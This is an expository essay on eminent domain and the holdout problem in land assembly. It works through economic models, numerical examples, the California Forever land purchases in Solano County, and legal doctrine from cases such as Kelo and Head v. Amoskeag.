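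His point about going around is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a pipeline has to cross 200 properties, and each owner has a 95% chance of accepting the company's offer. If the route is fixed, the chance that everyone accepts is about 1 in 28,500. If the company can instead choose among three neighbouring properties at each step, it gets stuck only where all three owners refuse, and its chance of finishing the line is about 98%.

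Voluntary assembly is harder where there is only one way through, such as at a mountain pass, a river crossing or the approach to a station. If ten of the 200 steps have no alternative, the chance of completing the route falls to 58%. The calculation also assumes that neighbours decide independently, but a campaign against a pipeline may persuade a whole valley to refuse. It further assumes that bends are cheap, but a high-speed railway cannot bend around a farmhouse as a power line can.

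A builder might tunnel under a holdout's land, but he would need her permission under the traditional doctrine that a landowner owns everything down to the centre of the earth. Block rejects that doctrine and would let the builder pass beneath her as long as he did not disturb her use of the surface. The depth required would depend on the ground, and would be much greater in the swamps around New Orleans than in the solid rock of Manhattan. Block's answer removes the owner's veto by redefining what she owns, and it does not obviously pay her anything, so some owners might prefer eminent domain.

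The case for compulsion therefore still holds for lines with narrow gaps and many owners. A federal appeals court wrote in 1992 that the danger of holdouts is the "principal argument" for giving the power of eminent domain to right-of-way companies, which build such lines. These companies also fit awkwardly into Kelly's division between public and private buyers. A private pipeline company whose route has to go through public hearings can't hide its plans any more than a highway department can. The division should therefore depend on whether the buyer could have kept its plan secret, and whether the buyer is public or private is only a rough guide to that.

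### California Forever

The largest recent test of secret buying took place in Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento. Technology investors wanted to build a city on farmland there. Their company, California Forever, bought land through a subsidiary, Flannery Associates, whose owners remained unknown for years.

Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from Flannery Associates' *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023), which gives only the buyer's side. Flannery estimated that land in the area had been worth $1,500 to $4,000 an acre. It began in 2017 with plots that were already for sale, and in November 2018 it wrote to most of the landowners at once. After that they knew that someone wanted nearly everything, even if they did not know who or why. The price rose:

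| Date | Price per acre | Land |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $4,500 | Plots already listed for sale |
| October 2018 | $5,700 | 279 acres, sold |
| November 2018 | $8,500 | Offers to several large owners |
| Early 2020 | $11,300 | Renewed offers |
| June 2021 | $12,250 | Offer matching the highest price paid so far |
| December 2022 | $17,200 | Two plots, agreed |

By May 2023, Flannery had bought or agreed to buy about 140 properties from some 400 owners and part-owners, for more than $800 million. It usually let sellers keep their income from wind turbines, and often let them go on using the land rent-free. Most owners accepted its offers. So voluntary assembly worked on a large scale, but it took more than five years and the price roughly quadrupled.

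Flannery then sued several families for fixing prices. It claimed they had caused at least $170 million in losses and asked for triple that, $510 million, as antitrust law allows. It quoted a 2022 text message in which one landowner wrote that the remaining owners should agree on what they wanted, so that Flannery's lawyer "cannot play owners against owners." Another wrote in an email that nobody was ruling out a sale and that "the question is when and at what price."

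Holdouts rarely explain themselves so clearly. One couple's conduct also looks strategic. According to Flannery Associates, the husband told his broker in May 2022 that $12,000 an acre was fine, and two months later the couple asked for $32,000.

Other evidence is weaker. The family that sold 279 acres for $5,700 an acre in October 2018 received an offer of $8,500 an acre for another 5,303 acres less than three weeks later. Flannery treats the family's eventual refusal as a sign of conspiracy. But those acres made up much of the family's ranch land, so selling them was a different decision from selling an outlying field. When the family later swapped land with Flannery, it refused to include one ranch. That may have been another tactic, or the family may have wanted to keep the ranch.

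The suit is also puzzling economically, because the models suggest that if Flannery needed every plot, owners who acted together might have been easier to deal with than owners who acted alone. A single seller of zinc and copper charges less for the pair than two separate sellers, and Menezes and Pitchford found that cooperation between owners removes delay. Collusion harms a buyer who could otherwise choose between plots. Flannery's complaint that the owners had stopped competing therefore makes most sense if the plots were partly interchangeable, in which case no single owner had much power to block the purchase. But Flannery did want its land to be contiguous, so some plots probably mattered more than others.

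In March 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that Flannery had adequately alleged a conspiracy, according to the law firm Shearman's summary, *Eastern District Of California Denies Motion To Dismiss Case*. A judge at that stage decides only whether the accusations, if true, would be enough to support the claim, although Courthouse News reported the ruling as a finding that price-fixing agreements existed. Most of the owners had settled by that September, when KQED's *Farmers Who Refused to Sell Land to California Forever Settle Suits* noted that some people saw the suit as an attempt to grab land. The last two settled at the end of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *California Forever developer settles price-fixing lawsuit with final defendants* (2026). No court decided whether the owners had broken the law. A farmer facing a $510 million claim may settle whether or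 not he did anything wrong, so it would be a mistake to call all of these late deals voluntary.

The company now has plenty of land but no permission to build a city on it. It withdrew a ballot measure in 2024 after a county report found that the project could leave the county and other local agencies with deficits of up to $200 million. The Real Deal's *Suisun City could annex land for California Forever* (2025) reports that the company secretly bought 60,000 acres, and that the council of nearby Suisun City voted 4–1 in January 2025 to look into annexing land outside its borders. Vallejo Sun's *Poll shows opposition to Suisun expansion for California Forever development* explains that annexation needs the approval of a county boundary commission but not a popular vote.

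That October, the company applied to have Suisun City, which covers 2,700 acres, annex another 22,873 acres, according to Downey Brand's *Suisun City Accepts California Forever’s Application for the Suisun Expansion Project* (2025). The plan is for about 400,000 people and uses less than half of the land the company bought, which suggests that many of the plots it fought over were not essential.

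Meanwhile, the company has turned to the state for faster environmental reviews and hired two former state senate leaders to make its case, according to Wolffe and Yu's *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push* (2026). Its pitch includes a large shipyard. In September 2025, county supervisors came under pressure to immediately endorse a bill to fast-track the shipyard, according to CalMatters' *Inside California Forever's high-pressure push to fast-track a shipyard* (2026).

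In late October 2026, the project was a leading issue in the five-way race for mayor of Suisun City (Jones 2026, *California Forever development looms large in five-way race for Suisun City mayor*). The city hopes to hold approval hearings in spring 2027 and expects the boundary commission to decide in 2027 or 2028 (Vallejo Sun, *Suisun City manager addresses concerns about city's expansion plan*).

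Disney had similar trouble in northern Virginia, where its agents secretly assembled about 3,000 acres for a new theme park. It announced the park in 1993 and abandoned it a year later, after residents and historians objected. Secrecy had kept the price down, but it also meant the neighbours had no say until Disney owned the land. The power to force sales would not have saved the park, because Disney already had the site.

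## Counting the costs of compulsion

Sometimes every voluntary method will fail, and a worthwhile project will be abandoned because one plot cannot be bought. Whether the state should have the power to take such plots depends on how these losses compare with the losses that compulsion can cause. Officials can take land for projects that are worth less than the homes they replace, and people can spend more on fighting over the power than it saves.

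### When compulsion breaks even

Let R be the surplus rescued from projects that owners would otherwise have blocked or delayed. Let O be the value that over-assembly destroys, and C the influence costs. The power to force sales raises total value only if

R > O + C.

Suppose a city uses the power for ten projects. Five would have gone ahead anyway, so they add nothing to R. Owners would have blocked three others, each of which creates a surplus of $2 million. The last two destroy $1.5 million each. The developer, the owners and the city together spend $400,000 per project on lobbyists, lawyers and appraisers. R is then $6 million, O is $3 million and C is $4 million. The city is $1 million worse off, although eight of its ten projects were worthwhile.

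C also includes money spent on projects that the authority rejects, because a developer who lobbies unsuccessfully has still used up resources. The condition leaves out the price that owners receive, since it only moves money from one person to another, so a power can meet the condition and still treat owners badly.

### Taking too much land

Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, argues that compulsion may replace a market that assembles too little land with an authority that takes too much. Suppose a hospital is expanding along a street and can stop after any plot. The market value of each plot is $90,000. In thousands of dollars, the plots are worth:

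| Plot | Added value to the hospital | Value to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 90 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 110 |
| 4 | 110 | 130 |
| 5 | 95 | 160 |

The hospital should get the first three plots. If it has to buy them at a single price because it can't tell who would accept less, it does best by buying two at 100 each. The third plot stays with its owner, which wastes 15. If the hospital can take land at market value, it takes all five plots, since even the last adds 95 and costs 90. Plots 4 and 5 are worth 290 to their owners and 205 to the hospital, so compulsion wastes 85.

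Both mistakes arise because the owners value their plots differently. If every owner valued her plot at 100, the hospital would buy the right four plots without compulsion, and with compulsion it would take one too many and waste only 5. Munch concludes that the costs of eminent domain are likely to be high where the market works badly. Evidence that voluntary assembly is hard may therefore also be evidence that forced sales are dangerous, which complicates the holdout argument.

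In principle, the fifth owner could pay the hospital not to take her plot. Keeping it is worth 70 more to her than the compensation, and the hospital would gain only 5 by taking it. But she would have to pay to keep her own house, and bargaining over such payments is expensive too.

Authorities do not always pay market value. Munch compared the prices Chicago paid for land in three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970 with her estimates of its market value. The owner of a $7,000 parcel received about $5,000. A $13,000 parcel brought roughly its market value, and a $40,000 parcel might bring two or three times its market value.

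Munch explains this by the cost of going to court. Owners usually paid their lawyers a share of whatever the court added to the city's last offer. A lawyer who takes a third and can raise the price by 20% earns $467 on a $7,000 parcel and $2,667 on a $40,000 one, though both cases require a minimum number of hours in court. The city had to use its own lawyers and get at least two appraisals even for a cheap parcel, but it could handle several similar parcels together. Owners of cheap property therefore tended to be outmatched in court. They also got less when they settled, because both sides bargained with the likely award in mind.

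The figures are rough because Munch estimated market values from sales elsewhere in the city, but the pattern appeared in all four kinds of zoning she examined. They also predate a 1971 federal law that added relocation payments. Later research does not suggest the problem has gone away. According to the Cato Institute reviewer, the studies Miceli surveyed found that some owners got more than market value but a larger share got less. If poor owners cannot afford to contest the price, officials will underestimate the cost of taking land in their neighbourhoods and will take too much of it.

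### Paying for the power

In Winn and McCarter's experiment, compulsion reduced delay, but disputes over the price offset most of that gain. The buyers in the experiment already had the power to take land. A real developer usually has to persuade a council or an agency first, and has a reason to try even when no owner is holding out.

Suppose twenty owners would each sell for $105,000, and a developer values their combined site at $2.4 million. He can buy it for $2.1 million and gain $300,000. If the city takes the plots for him at their market value of $90,000 each, he pays $1.8 million and gains $600,000. He would therefore spend up to $300,000 lobbying for a forced sale, even though it creates no more value than the voluntary one.

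Lopez and Clark (2013), in *The Problem with the Holdout Problem*, add this kind of political failure to Miceli's model of strategic holdouts. Officials with discretion can force sales that do not make land use more efficient. These takings replace voluntary exchange, which would have worked better, and they attract rent seeking, which is spending money to win a transfer rather than to create something. Lopez and Clark conclude that holdouts justify eminent domain only if the market's failures are larger than the political ones. Their model makes the generous assumption that officials can tell strategic refusals from sincere ones. Officials who can't would make mistakes even if nobody lobbied them.

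The owners have a free-rider problem that the developer does not, so they may lobby less hard than he does even when they have more to lose. Suppose the same site is worth only $1.9 million to the developer, and each of the twenty plots is worth $100,000 to its owner. A forced sale at market value gains the developer $100,000 and costs the owners $200,000 in total. But each owner loses only $10,000, and a campaign that saves one house saves all twenty, so each would like her neighbours to pay for it.

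The Cato Institute reviewer blames corporate lobbying for some of the best-known American takings. In 1981, Detroit forced about 4,000 people out of the Poletown neighbourhood so that General Motors could build a factory. The drug company Pfizer lobbied for the plan in *Kelo*, where the city cleared the land but nobody built the project.

### What cities got for the land

Lopez gives more recent examples in the Independent Institute's *Kelo's Legacy* (2026). In 2022, North Carolina made a deal with the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast for an electric vehicle plant. The state pledged $450 million and seized dozens of homes and a church, but the plant never opened, and the state is now suing the company for $80 million. In 2020, Freeport, Texas, set out to take a historic neighbourhood without a specific plan for it, hoping to lease the site to a developer one day. An appeals court ruled against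 the city in 2025.

Lopez opposes such takings and chose cases that went wrong, so those cases do not show how often takings fail. Estimating that requires a full list of a city's takings. Levine-Schnur and Wagner (2025) use one covering twenty-nine years in New York City in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*. They compared the number of jobs and businesses on land the city took for economic development with the number on land 200 to 400 metres away. Both fell slightly on the taken land relative to the comparison land, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no benefits to neighbouring plots up to 800 metres away.

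This is strong evidence against officials' promises of a jobs boom, but weaker evidence about R, because a block of flats can be worth far more than the buildings it replaces without employing anyone. The city also averaged only six or seven taking projects a year for all purposes, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Levine-Schnur and Wagner also found that takings for economic development became 90% less likely after *Kelo*, although New York State passed no law against them. They think public anger restrained the city, but accept that it may have run out of suitable sites. If anger was the reason, political failure has some limits that Lopez and Clark's argument leaves out, because owners who cannot outspend a developer can still put public pressure on elected officials.

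### Owners who build too much or too little

The prospect of a taking also changes what people do with their land. Suppose an owner can spend $50,000 on an extension that will be worth $60,000 to her as long as the house stands, but there is a 40% chance that a developer will want the site and knock the house down. On average the extension is worth only 60% of $60,000, or $36,000, so she should not build it.

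If the city would compensate her in full, she gets $60,000 from the extension whether or not the house survives, so she builds it. If the developer has to bargain with her and they split the surplus equally, the extension adds only $30,000 to her price. The house is worth $60,000 more to her, but the surplus shrinks by the same amount, and she loses her half of that. Her average return is then $48,000, so she does not build.

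This effect drives a model that Ed Nosal first set out alone (Nosal (2007), in *Private Takings*) and later developed with Alessandro Marchesiani (Marchesiani and Nosal (2014), in *Private Takings*). In the model, owners invest in their buildings before they know whose land a developer will want. Everyone knows what everything is worth, and when the government takes an owner's land, she receives its full value to her. The results therefore do not depend on low compensation.

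In the 2014 version, the developer bargains with the owners one after another. In each negotiation, he makes the final offer with probability β, and otherwise the owner makes it. If he needs A plots, he ends up with a share β^A of the surplus. When β is 90%, for instance, he keeps 90% of the surplus with one owner and 59% with five. The model's holdout problem is that he buys too few plots because each extra owner reduces his share.

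Eminent domain gives the developer all the bargaining power. He keeps the whole surplus, so he wants the number of plots that maximizes it, given the buildings already there. But the owners no longer have a share of the surplus to protect, so they invest even more in buildings that he may demolish. Compulsion helps only if the gain from better-sized projects exceeds the loss from this extra investment. With a single owner there is no holdout problem, and compulsion can help only by discouraging a project that should not happen.

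Marchesiani and Nosal work out an example with thirty owners. The figures below are total welfare on a scale where the project's surplus is about 24,000:

| Chance that the developer makes the final offer | Voluntary sale | Eminent domain | Collective bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 794 | 772 | 787 |
| 96.6% | 776 | 772 | 823 |
| 89.4% | 257 | 772 | 929 |

Eminent domain makes things worse in the first two rows, even though a holdout problem exists, and better in the third. Marchesiani and Nosal say that it helps only when the developer has very little bargaining power, but a developer with an 89% chance of making the final offer does not seem weak. The losses in the table are at most 22, or about 0.1% of the project's surplus, while the gain is 515, or about 2%. They chose these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, but the example gives little reason to think that overbuilding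 is a serious cost.

The last column shows a policy Marchesiani and Nosal prefer, in which the government makes the developer and all the owners negotiate together. The developer's share no longer falls with each extra owner, and the owners keep their bargaining power, so the owners overbuild less. In the model this always beats eminent domain, but that result depends on everyone knowing everyone's values. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that when values are private, large groups that need unanimous agreement tend to reject good projects. Marchesiani and Nosal's conclusion that governments should never use eminent domain to transfer land between private owners is therefore too strong.

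Nosal also points out that officials cannot observe how serious a holdout problem is. Developers have a reason to exaggerate it, since compulsion gets them cheaper land, and owners have a reason to deny it.

For most homes, the chance of a taking is too small to affect building much, as the Cato Institute reviewer argues. If that chance were 1% instead of 40%, the extension would be worth $59,400 on average, and the owner would make a mistake only if building it cost between $59,400 and $60,000.

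Owners who expect a taking and low compensation may invest too little in their property. A landlord who hears that the city will clear his street in five years may leave the roof unrepaired, because a court might not compensate him for the work. Munch adds that tenants become reluctant to rent there, which lowers the property's value further. A city that announces a clearance long in advance could therefore cause some of the decline it later cites as a reason for the clearance. Other owners may pay for improvements that appraisers overvalue, or arrange sham sales at high prices to use as evidence.

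### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency founded in 1933, used compulsion on a large scale to build dams. Its Norris Dam project alone required more than 125,000 acres and displaced 15,750 people, according to *Norris, TN*.

The Army Corps of Engineers had proposed low dams for navigation and flood control. David Lilienthal, the TVA board member in charge of land policy, preferred high dams, which flood more land but would also generate electricity. Facing South (1995) quotes him admitting that planners who spent their days marking up maps were tempted to develop "a kind of Alexander-the-Great complex." The electricity may have been worth the extra land, but the TVA could choose the larger design without finding out whether the owners would sell at a price that made it worthwhile.

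In *The use of eminent domain in land assembly*, Kitchens (2014) used the agency's records to study families at one reservoir. Whether a family held out depended on how long it had held its land, how many properties it owned and how much debt it had. Kitchens takes this to mean that the holdouts valued their land highly, so many of the refusals were probably sincere.

Holding out raised the price by about 5%, or $200 on a farm worth $4,000, and only owners who had received low first offers gained from it. The agency could condemn a family's land if they refused to sell, so the small gain does not show how much they could have demanded in an ordinary sale. It does suggest that the process corrected some low offers, but only for owners who were willing to fight them, not for those who accepted because they were afraid of court.

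### The defence from rare use

Defenders of eminent domain think such cases give a misleading picture of how cities use it now. Mihaly (2007), drawing on a career representing cities in redevelopment, writes in *Living in the Past* that condemnation is rare, especially of homes, and that San Francisco had not condemned a residence in more than thirty years. Cities avoid it because it is unpopular and because the total cost, including legal fees, is usually about a third above market value. About 85% of cases settle before trial, a figure that comes from a 1967 study of one New York county.

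Compensation is also more generous than the constitutional minimum. Mihaly explains that a homeowner displaced by a federally funded project could receive up to $22,500 towards a comparable house, plus moving costs. Garnett adds in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain* that officials may avoid property that people are strongly attached to. In the 1950s, for example, Chicago seems to have rerouted its freeways around Catholic churches. Avoiding such property would reduce over-assembly, though a congregation is also much better at organizing a protest than a street of tenants.

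For Mihaly, the power to force a sale matters most as a threat, because the threat alone gets owners to sell. Frequent settlement does reduce C. If a trial takes $20,000 of lawyers' and appraisers' work, taking all twenty plots in court would cost $400,000. If seventeen owners settle, the three remaining trials would cost $60,000.

It tells us much less about O. In Miceli and Segerson's model, owners under threat also settle every time, for less than their land is worth to them. Some cities also use the power often. Charleston, West Virginia, condemned 523 properties for 47 projects between the 1960s and 2006, and 28 of those projects were private.

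Mihaly's best example of a project that needed compulsion is the Ferry Building in San Francisco. By the 1990s it was in disrepair, and the city's port wanted to turn it into a food market with offices above, using the office rent to pay for the restoration. A private club, the World Trade Club, had a long lease on part of the third floor and refused generous terms because it did not want to move. The port started to condemn the lease, and the club then agreed to move to comparable rooms nearby. The restored building became one of the busiest public places in the area.

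The project was probably worth much more than the club's attachment to its rooms, so compulsion may well have created value here. But the port already owned the building and had to deal with only one tenant, whose refusal was apparently sincere, so compulsion did not overcome a holdout in land assembly. On Miceli's account, this is a bilateral monopoly like the one in *Peevyhouse*, and the port and the club should have been left to negotiate. Defending the port's action requires a broader justification than the holdout argument, such as the public's enjoyment of the waterfront, which the port could not fully charge for.

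### Evidence that would decide between them

The state reforms after *Kelo* let researchers compare places with and without the power to force sales. *The Long-Term Impact of Kelo v. City of New London* (Lopez, Pace and Murphy, 2025) reviews quantitative research on how the fifty states responded. Lopez (2026) reports that several studies found no measurable harm to economic development from limits on takings.

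This result is consistent with both sides' positions. If condemnation is as rare as Mihaly says, losing a few good projects would hardly affect a state's employment figures. The states also chose their own reforms. Levine-Schnur and Wagner cite research showing that states with more economic freedom, more valuable new housing and less inequality were more likely to adopt stronger limits, and those states might have grown faster even without the limits.

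Following particular sites would be more useful. Researchers could list the sites where a city was considering compulsion just before a ban and revisit them ten years later. If developers had assembled most of them anyway and paid the owners more, the power to compel sales had mainly been lowering prices. If the sites were still divided, and their owners had sold one by one for little more than market value, the ban had probably blocked worthwhile projects. If the owners were still living there and turning down good offers, the ban had probably prevented over-assembly.

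Researchers could estimate C from legal bills and lobbying records if they included projects that cities rejected. O is the hardest to measure because it depends on what the land was worth to people who no longer have it. A city could ask owners to name a binding price before it announces a project, but that would reveal the plan. It could also survey them after they have moved, but an owner can then say she would have refused $160,000 without having to turn the money down.

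## Deciding which projects qualify for compulsion

A judge or legislator has to decide whether a project justifies a forced sale before demolition starts, while researchers can wait ten years to see whether the site was worth assembling. Judges and legislators therefore need a rule based on facts they can check at the time, such as whether the project could go elsewhere, who will own the land afterwards and how much the old owners will receive. Legal scholars have proposed several such rules. Most accept that holdouts can justify a forced sale, but they disagree about which holdouts count and who should identify them.

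### Thick and thin markets

American judges usually ask whether a taking has a public purpose. In 1986, Merrill argued that they should ask whether the government needs to force a sale to achieve that purpose. The answer depends on the market for the property. In a thick market, the buyer can choose among many sellers, so an owner who asks too much loses the sale. In a thin market, one or a few owners control what the buyer needs and can hold out. Merrill would allow takings in thin markets and expect the government to buy in thick ones.

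This test applies to more than land assembly. In the early 1980s, the city of Oakland tried to condemn its football team, the Raiders, to stop it from moving to Los Angeles. The market was extremely thin because there was only one such team, but the city had nothing to assemble. Miceli, who thinks a true holdout problem requires several owners, would presumably have left the city and the team to bargain.

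The basic version of Merrill's test leaves judges little to do, because he expects the expense of condemnation to make governments buy land wherever the market functions. But the expense has this effect only if it exceeds what the government saves on the price. Suppose each owner would sell for $105,000, compensation is $90,000, and each condemnation costs $10,000 in appraisals and legal work. Taking the land is then $5,000 cheaper than buying it, even in a thick market.

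Merrill also saw that cost alone would not restrain takings enough, and he wanted judges to examine some of them more closely. He was concerned about owners who are attached to their property, since market value leaves out that attachment. This concern applies to a family home but not to an investor's empty lot. He was also concerned about takings whose surplus goes to one or a few private parties, because those parties will spend money competing for it. Lopez and Clark weigh this political failure against market failure.

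His last refinement deals with buyers who created their own difficulty. For example, a company might buy five acres on the edge of a town, where dozens of farms are for sale and it could have bought ten. After building a factory, it finds that it needs the neighbour's five acres to expand. It now faces a thin market only because it didn't buy enough land when the market was thick. If it can take the neighbour's land at market value, it has little reason to plan better next time.

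A judge can check much of this without estimating anyone's reservation price. She can see whether people live on the land, whether a single company will receive it, and what the company could have bought before it committed itself. Deciding how much each fact should count is harder. A family home on the only possible route for a rail tunnel gives her a reason to look closely, but the tunnel may still be worth building. Kelly's simpler rule denies most private developers the power to force a sale because they can buy land in secret.

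### Holdouts created by the terrain

Epstein argues in *Kelo at the Crossroads of Constitutional and Administrative Law* (2025) that the state may take land for the public to use, and may also force a sale to a private party where unusual physical conditions create a serious holdout problem. He rejects plain transfers from one private owner to another, but criticizes judges and lawyers who would limit takings to facilities the public can use for ignoring owners who exploit a company's dependence on their land.

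He draws the distinction from old cases about railways, mines and mills. In *Dayton Gold & Silver Mining Co. v. Seawell* (1876), the Nevada Supreme Court compared railways with hotels. A hotel company that cannot buy one corner can build on another, but a railway needs "the most feasible and direct route". A mining company has even less choice, because it has to dig where the ore is. The owner of a nearby field can therefore demand a large part of the ore's value for letting carts cross land worth very little.

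The US Supreme Court accepted similar arguments. In *Clark v. Nash* (1905), it let a farmer in dry country bring irrigation water through a ditch across someone else's land. The Court stressed that a state's soil and climate could make such a power necessary. In *Strickley v. Highland Boy Gold Mining Co.* (1906), it let a mining company take a right of way through the air to carry ore over a neighbour's land to a railway station two miles away.

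Epstein pays particular attention to *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885), which concerned a dam that powered a mill and flooded farmland upstream. New Hampshire allowed such dams only after officials had reviewed the project, and the builder had to pay the farmers 50% more than their loss. The premium gives the farmers a share of the surplus, whose division had concerned Epstein in his 1985 book on takings. A road open to everyone spreads its benefits widely, whereas a company that takes land at market value keeps the whole gain.

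A fixed premium is a crude way to share a surplus. If the developer in the two-plot example had to pay 50% above each plot's market value of $90,000, the plots would cost him $270,000. He would give up a site worth $250,000 to him, even though the owners value the land at only $200,000. A mining company that needs a strip of pasture worth $2,000 to open a mine worth $1 million would pay only an extra $1,000, so the farmer would get a thousandth of the gain. The same premium can therefore stop good projects that use a lot of land while barely affecting those that use little. It does protect owners against a developer who could otherwise take both plots for $180,000 and put them to a use worth only $190,000.

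Epstein denies that *Kelo* involved a holdout, because Susette Kelo, the homeowner in the case, had put up a sign saying that her house was not for sale, and because the city did not need her land to complete its project. The sign is weaker evidence than he suggests. It may show that she was not bargaining for a higher price, but a sincere refusal can block a project as completely as a strategic one. His point about the city's needs is much stronger, because an owner cannot hold up a project that can go ahead without her land.

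Epstein's emphasis on physical conditions also leaves out places like an old city block with a hundred owners, which can be as hard to assemble as a railway route even though it has no mountain or river. He seems to recognize this when he discusses *Goldstein v. New York State Urban Development Corp.* (2009), in which New York's highest court allowed takings for a mixed development with a basketball arena in Brooklyn. He considers it a much closer case because it raised serious assembly problems. An arena depends on the terrain no more than a hotel does, so he may be willing to consider compulsion for some city projects.

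### Necessity and a share of the gain

Claeys, in *Assembly, Public Use, and Reciprocity-of-Advantage Regulation* (2025), would be stricter with private projects. He accepts eminent domain for roads, military bases and common carriers (companies with a legal duty to serve everyone). When land is to pass from one private owner to another for private use, he thinks the state should instead use its power to regulate, which requires it to show that force is necessary and that the people it forces will share fairly in the benefits. American lawyers call the second condition an average reciprocity of advantage.

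His clearest example is an underground oil field with many owners. Pressure in the field helps push the oil to the surface. If every owner drills as fast as possible, the pressure runs out and some oil stays in the ground. Suppose ten owners would recover 60,000 barrels in total by drilling separately, while one operator could recover 100,000. If the state puts the field under one operator and divides the oil equally, each owner gets 10,000 barrels instead of 6,000. It is reasonable to assume they all want this, because nobody can use the oil until it is above ground.

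One landowner on a street may want a garden, another a workshop, and a third may be waiting for a good offer. Claeys argues that people build different life projects around their property and that we cannot measure the value of these projects on a single scale. He objects to the Nevada court's complaint in *Dayton* about "obstinate" individuals, because owning land includes being free to decline to join someone else's project. Where owners have different plans, he would allow compulsion only if a few of them make it nearly impossible for many others to use their own property.

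Owners compare these projects with money whenever they decide whether to sell. Someone who would leave her house for $160,000 but not for $150,000 has made a fairly precise comparison. Claeys needs only the weaker claim that officials cannot make the comparison for her, and we already have good reason to accept that because reservation prices are hidden. The stronger claim, that the projects cannot be compared with money at all, would undermine his own rule, because no court could then say what share of the gain would be fair in return for a family's home.

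*Coster v. Tide Water Company* (1866) shows how a scheme can fail Claeys's test. New Jersey had created a company to drain the tidal marshes along Newark Bay, and the company wanted a permanent rent from the land it drained. Coster and other owners sued, a judge blocked the scheme, and the appeals court agreed. The drainage was not for public use, because the company would keep the rents. It also failed as a regulation for the owners' benefit, because none of them had asked for the drainage, the company was an outsider, and the rent seemed far out of proportion to the improvement.

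The owners could have lost even if the drainage was worthwhile. Suppose draining a plot cost $300 and raised its value from $1,000 to $1,500, a net gain of $200. But if the right to collect the rent was worth $700, the owner would be left with $800, down from $1,000.

The Supreme Court upheld a different New Jersey drainage law in *Wurts v. Hoagland* (1885). Under this law, five owners had to petition before a state board could order the work, and the owners whose land it improved paid for it. The law helped owners drain land that none of them could drain alone. A petition from five owners does not prove that the rest agreed, but it is better evidence of a common interest than a proposal from a company that owns none of the land.

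Courts also kept some private powers within narrow limits. Massachusetts let mill owners flood land upstream if they paid for the damage. In *Bates v. Weymouth Iron Co.* (1851), a company with a mill dam on a river built a second dam on a brook to store water for reuse, and this flooded Bates's land. The court refused to extend the law to the second dam because the company was reusing water rather than drawing new power from the river.

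Claeys thinks it is much easier to build around a few residents than to build a mill without flooding the land upstream. New London spared a well-connected social club that did not fit its plan. If the project could go ahead with the club in place, it could probably have gone ahead with a few houses in place too.

Sharing the gain is harder than Claeys's examples suggest. He says owners should receive an equitable part of the assembled site's value, but he gives no formula. In the two-plot example, splitting the $50,000 surplus equally among the two owners and the developer gives each owner $116,700. Dividing the whole value by how much land each person contributed gives each owner $125,000 and the developer nothing, so he would not build. A court would also see only the market values, so it would think the surplus was $70,000, and an equal split would give each owner $113,300. This is still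 more than the $100,000 at which each owner values her plot, so a share of the gain can protect owners even when the court misjudges what their land is worth to them.

But under Claeys's division between public and private uses, a farmer forced to give up a field for a private mine would get a share of the mine's gain, while a farmer forced to give up the same amount of land for a railway might get only market value. If fairness requires a share in the first case, it is unclear why the railway's duty to carry passengers removes that requirement in the second.

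### Letting companies take land themselves

In *Private Takings* (2009), a law article that shares its title with Nosal's economic papers, Bell argues that forced transfers are justified when the taker would be a better owner than the present one and strategic behaviour blocks a voluntary sale. Neither condition requires the taker to be a government. If a private company meets both, Bell would often let it take the land directly, with proper compensation, instead of asking a city to take the land and pass it on.

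Bell argues that current law tests neither condition. Suppose a government wants to preserve the habitat of an endangered species and can do so cheaply by owning the land. It also wants to take over every airline because the public is panicking about safety, although private airlines with public inspections would be just as safe and much more efficient. Both takings put property in public hands, so a rule about public ownership would allow both, even though the government is a better owner only of the habitat.

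Private takings have precedents in the old railway and mill laws. Pennsylvania went further and let the owner of a landlocked plot take a private road across a neighbour's land. Its colonial land grants had included an extra 6% of land for roads, and a state court relied on this allowance to uphold the law in 2008. The state's supreme court set that ruling aside in 2010 and required the public to be the main beneficiary.

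Bell wants to remove the government mainly because officials do not spend their own money. They may think about the next election, or about a future job with the company that wants the land. A company that has to pay for what it takes will at least compare the price with what the land is worth to it. This works only if the price is right. If market value is too low, the company will take too much land, especially if it does not need a council's approval. Private takings would also still need a judge to check that the company is the better owner and that a sale was impossible.

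Bell also counts a bilateral monopoly as a strategic barrier. If one person owned the only valley suitable for a reservoir, Bell would allow a forced sale, while Miceli would leave the two sides to bargain.

### Who should decide

All these tests require someone to judge whether a market has failed. Merrill no longer thinks the Constitution gives this task to the courts. In *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* (2025), he reads "for public use" as defining when the government must pay, not as forbidding takings that judges consider private. He still treats holdouts as the main reason nearly all advanced economies have a power of eminent domain. He says some property gives its owner a "situational monopoly", and that this is mostly a problem with land, which was at stake in 304 of the 308 appellate cases he surveyed in 1986.

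On this view, legislators decide when to use the power and must clearly authorize anyone else who uses it. Merrill argues that courts have never found a defensible line between public and private projects. For example, a rule that land must be open to the public would stop the state from helping a landlocked owner or straightening awkward boundaries. He also thinks voters can protect themselves, and points to the backlash against *Kelo*.

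Federal law is close to Merrill's position. Under *Kelo* and the two earlier decisions it relied on, *Berman v. Parker* (1954) and *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), judges uphold a taking if it is rationally related to any conceivable public purpose. States can set stricter limits, and many have.

*Bowers Development v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency* shows how little the federal test requires. Bowers had a contract to buy land in Utica, New York, for a medical building. The owners of a competing building next door wanted the site for parking, and the county agency set out to take it for them. A New York appeals court approved the taking in 2024 because a parking lot might relieve congestion. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2025, which left *Kelo* in place but did not endorse the New York ruling.

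Epstein sees the taking as an attempt to suppress competition, and notes that Bowers's project would also have brought all the benefits the agency claimed, such as jobs and better healthcare. Judges applying Merrill's 1986 test would also have had reasons to be suspicious, because the land was going to a single private company, and that company could have secured enough parking before it built.

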